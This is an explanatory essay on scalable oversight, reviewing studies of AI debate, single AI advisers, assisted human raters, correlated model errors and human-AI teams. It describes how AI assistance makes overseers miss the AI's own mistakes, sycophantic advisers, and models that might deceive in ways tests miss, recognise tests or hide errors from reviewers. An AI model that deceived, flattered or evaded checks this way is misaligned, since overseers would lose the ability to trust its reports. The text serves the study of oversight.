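A team can also test its verifiers by planting errors for them to find. Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Major revision, minor accountability*, had four models review 200 published papers, each with one deliberate error added. Most of the reviews missed it. The models also differed greatly in severity. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every paper, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only minor revisions to most of them. A verifier that rejects everything lets no errors through, but its rejections don't distinguish flawed work from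 sound work, so the team should include sound work in the test as well. Some of the planted errors should be like the one Oppenheim found, where each step looks right but the test measures the wrong thing, because a verifier that finds every wrong sign in an equation may still miss errors of that kind.

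## Whether people assisted by AI can check AI

Planting errors can show how well an AI verifier works, but a person still has to decide what to do with its verdicts. Scalable oversight aims to keep people able to make such decisions as AI takes on harder work. Most readers can check a model's summary of a news story, but hardly anyone can tell whether it has found every security flaw in a million lines of code, so the person checking will want help from AI. Her opinion may then come from the system she is judging, or from another that makes the same mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call this a "dependency trap". People most want AI's help where their own judgement is weakest, but they need that judgement to tell whether the help is reliable.

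### One adviser or two opponents

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to check AI. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the truthful side should usually win, even if the judge could not have found the answer alone. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They usually assign the side at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

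*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which AIs read a text that human judges could not see. Judges who followed a debate between AIs about the text answered up to 88% of questions correctly. When a single AI advised them instead, judges agreed more often with stronger models, so a stronger adviser made them less accurate. But people often bring strong opinions to a question, and these judges had little reason to hold an opinion about a text they had never read.

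For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Typical claims were specific, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, so someone with mainstream views could easily get them wrong.

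Each judge first marked a claim true or false and stated their confidence. They then either questioned one copy of GPT-4o, which argued for its assigned side, or followed a debate between two copies and questioned either one. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the AIs could cite reference sources. Finally, the judge gave a second verdict. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
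|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Most of this gain came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptical judges, the gain was under 5 points, which could be due to chance.

### Wrong verdicts in every hundred

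At these rates, judges would give about 30 wrong verdicts in 100 after a debate and 40 after a session with a single adviser. Before any help, they were wrong 37 to 39 times in 100, so debate removed about seven errors and the adviser added one or two. For the single adviser, the session counts reported by Rahman and colleagues work out to 16 wrong verdicts in 100 when it argued for the right answer and 63 when it argued for the wrong one.

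In this experiment, debate's advantage over a single adviser came from protecting judges' true beliefs, and it was no better at correcting false ones. By the same counts, about 45% of the judges who began mistaken ended up right after a debate, and about 46% did after talking to the adviser. Among the judges who began right, 15% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 31% after a session with the adviser.

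A sycophantic adviser would do worse than one whose side is random, because it would always take the judge's side. Only 19% of mistaken judges ended up right when the adviser agreed with them, compared with 75% when it contradicted them. Debate falls between the two at 45%, because one debater argues against the judge and the other argues in the judge's favour. The most useful partner for a person with a false belief would tell them they were wrong, but nobody can arrange that without already knowing the answer.

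The single adviser also made judges' confidence less informative. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

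Real advisers are right more than half the time, though, which changes the comparison. If an adviser is right in a share a of cases and judges respond to it as they did here, the number of wrong verdicts in 100 is

16a + 63(1 − a)

The judge would make fewer mistakes than the 30 per 100 answers made with debate once the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge would make about 21 mistakes, but accepting every answer unread would leave only 10. The judge would catch about 4 of the adviser's 10 mistakes and turn about 14 of its right answers into wrong verdicts.

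### When judges know the AI is usually right

People would probably treat a reliable adviser differently from how they treated one that was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions outside their knowledge with help from a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

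In the second study, participants could research the model's long answers online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A web search may not be an effective outside check, because a person who expects an answer to be right may look for pages that support it and stop when they find one.

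In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people talking with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models learn more.

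### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison with human judges, and its results are less favourable to debate than its title suggests. It describes five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, one of which was true. About half of the participants held a false belief about the general subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser.

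Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the final gap of 9 points could be due to chance. A score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing between two statements.

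Carro and colleagues improved accuracy by combining several judges' independent verdicts. When they weighted each judge's vote by confidence, groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate. Letting judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further, even though pairs of people can gain from talking when they answer privately first. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Three quarters of the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right, but these made up only 28% of the total.

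### How AI assistance changes which errors people miss

A human judge's value, like that of any second checker, depends on how often the judge is right when the AI is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with tasks that included recognising deceptive replies and unsafe plans. They compared the most common answer among three human raters with an AI's answer.

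Unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different ones. The raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. In another condition, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons but no confidence levels. Raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own fell to 20.6%.

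Sonnet's help weakened oversight by making raters more likely to share its errors. The raters and Sonnet were both wrong on 22 questions in 100 without assistance, and on 28 with Sonnet's help. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13. The correlation between their errors, calculated from the reported percentages, rose from about 0.39 to 0.62, which is close to the 0.60 that Shi and colleagues found between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

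A second form of assistance had much the same effect. Gemini divided each task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its work. People working alone recognised detailed unsafe plans 89.7% of the time, but did so less often with either kind of help.

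The study did not establish that the assistance caused these changes, because it compared conditions without treating them as a randomised experiment. The pattern is still worrying because the list of candidates often included the right answer. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about deception and 16% on one about emotional conversations. They did not know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so the wrong answer may have looked better to them too, or come with a more convincing explanation.

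### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

If assisted people come to share an AI's errors, another AI might seem a better check. How much it helps depends on how similar the two models are, which is difficult to measure because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

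CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. The scale is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

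An ordinary correlation of errors records only whether each model was right, so it treats two different wrong answers as the same mistake. CAPA counts them as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their predictions are nearly identical even though their final answers differ.

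Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This partly reflected accuracy, since models that tend to be right give similar answers. But the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

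The bias extended beyond models from the same family, so using a judge from another company does not necessarily remove it. A manager who favours applicants who think like him has a similar problem, which gets worse if the applicants all think alike. The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure, and finds that models from the same developer share more errors.

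Both results come from models that are now old, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only with multiple-choice questions. They don't know why the trend exists, though harder questions explain little of it. More recent comparisons suggest that the problem persists, and that it is much smaller between models and unassisted people.

| Task | Correlation between models | Comparison with people |
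|---|---|---|
| Safety-related questions | 0.60 | 0.41 between people and a model |
| Detecting fake images offered as legal evidence | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model |
| Forecasting events | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters |

The second row comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) and the third from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which takes its human figures from older research. The forecasting row shows only that three models add less variety than three human forecasters, because it does not directly compare people with models.

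Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a subject and had them confer in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one Claude model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models alone. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

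### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Most research on human-AI teams concerns ordinary work such as diagnosis or classification, but it includes far more experiments than the oversight literature. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each difference as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely new set of experiments.

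| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with its better member | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. In the 2024 analysis, pairs outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

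In one of the experiments, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

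This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is stronger. But comparing the pair with its better member is not quite the right test of an overseer. An AI whose trustworthiness is in question can't be used alone, so a pair with slightly lower average accuracy could still be worthwhile if it caught the most dangerous mistakes. The results from Shi and colleagues are more troubling in this respect, because the assisted raters caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

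*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the studies in the first meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that human–AI pairs do better when people learn the correct answer after each decision, and that explanations without such feedback are associated with performance losses. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. Neither finding establishes a cause, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

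Correlated errors were also a risk in the 2026 analysis itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and an agent from a different model family audited a sample. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. They checked 30 papers themselves at each stage but describe this as a sanity check.

A team at Google DeepMind found that people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone on a task where the AI was better than the people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave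 the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving people the final say on only those sentences raised total accuracy to 89.3%.

Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Errors fell from about 12 to 9 per 100 sentences. When people saw the reasoning and verdict too, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. In a later round, the evidence no longer helped the raters, who by then had become more skilled.

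This method relies on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. An AI that is confidently wrong, or that deliberately conceals a mistake, would seldom have its answer sent to a person. Shi and colleagues tried similar methods on their safety tasks, and on average combining the person and the AI did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone.

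### How overseers might regain their independence

Training a model on human approval can raise the error rates of the people who evaluate it. Supporters of scalable oversight can accept this and most of the evidence above, and still reply that overseers depend on AI because of how researchers arrange the checking. They can argue that a judge who sees one AI's advice on every question has no way to notice a mistake she shares with it, and that researchers could show her advice from three AIs instead.

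One approach is to have a second AI argue against the first. Its job is to find fault, so its objections do not depend on whether the judge likes them. This directly addresses sycophancy. Results from Rahman and colleagues support the approach, since far fewer judges abandoned a correct answer when somebody was defending that answer.

Another option is to audit a random sample. The overseer accepts most answers provisionally, and experts examine a few thoroughly without the AI's advice. If they check 300 answers chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the answers are wrong. Researchers have also designed forms of debate that narrow a long dispute to a few points for a person to judge. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people may make mistakes when carrying out a check. Its guarantees therefore depend on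 how often they do, and on how often a correctly performed check still lets a false claim through.

The overseer can also mix in questions whose answers she already knows. If an AI argues for 100 wrong answers and her judges accept 63 of them, she knows that their acceptance is weak evidence that an answer is right. She can then change how the AI assists the judges and measure again. Showing the judges their results may also help them learn when to trust an AI.

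For many tasks, this reply seems right. An expert can find out whether a factual claim is accurate or a program has a particular flaw, even if it takes all day. The audit is then an outside check, which the team can use to judge how far to trust the work it did not audit.

### Questions to which nobody knows the answer

Alignment researchers often ask questions that have no available answer. Suppose a team has trained a model to stop deceiving its users, and the model now passes every test for honesty. The team wants to know whether the model has become honest or has learned to deceive in ways the tests miss. They can't look up the answer, and an expert who spends a month on the question may still not know.

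Two AIs could argue about the possibly deceptive model, but they would lack an advantage that debaters had in the experiments. There, one side was always right, and in the experiments by Khan and Rahman the debaters could quote sources that bore on the answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. In a debate about the possibly deceptive model, both sides may be wrong, or neither may think of the decisive objection. This is more likely if the debaters are copies of one model, as they were in Rahman's and Carro's experiments.

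The judge's own uncertainty would make matters worse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in an answer, AI persuaded them equally well of true and false answers. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Those people talked with a single AI, and debate may work better. In Rahman's experiment, judges who began with low confidence were right 76.7% of the time after a debate and 56.4% after talking to a single adviser. But the debaters could cite published research that supported the truth, and there may be none on an open question.

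More capable AI will not necessarily make debate more reliable either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rates of all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

An audit's accuracy depends on how well the auditors can spot errors. Experts who can't answer a question alone will be tempted to use AI, and may then miss the same errors the AI does. Suppose 10 of every 100 conclusions from a model are wrong and auditors catch only 21% of the errors, the rate for raters with Sonnet's help. They will find about two errors per 100 conclusions and report that the model is 98% accurate. Auditing more conclusions would make that estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the true figure of 90%.

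Researchers can still test judges on questions with known answers, because they can create such questions. They can train one model to deceive in a particular way, leave another alone, and see whether the judges can tell which is which. If the judges fail, researchers should not rely on their opinion of the model they are worried about. If the judges succeed, they can detect a kind of deception that researchers knew how to produce, but that model might have learned another kind or might recognise the test.

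It is hard to show that success carries over even between closely related questions. Carro and colleagues had some judges follow a debate on one claim and then asked them about another claim on the same subject. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, but the uncertainty range was 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

A team can make progress by replacing part of an open question, such as whether a model is honest, with a question it can test, such as whether the model will report its own mistake when it believes nobody is checking. The team can run this test many times in different settings. Each result rules out some ways in which the model might be deceptive, though someone still has to judge whether the tests cover the ways that matter. Shi and colleagues similarly recommend that AI supply evidence, tests and smaller tasks that people can verify for themselves.

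For that judgement, the team should ask some people for their opinion before they see any AI's. Unassisted raters caught 37% of Sonnet's errors, which is poor for a final check but well above the 21% that assisted raters caught. If the unassisted group disagrees with the AI, the team can look for an experiment that could settle the disagreement. If nobody can think of one, the team should record the question as unanswered, no matter how many models agree.
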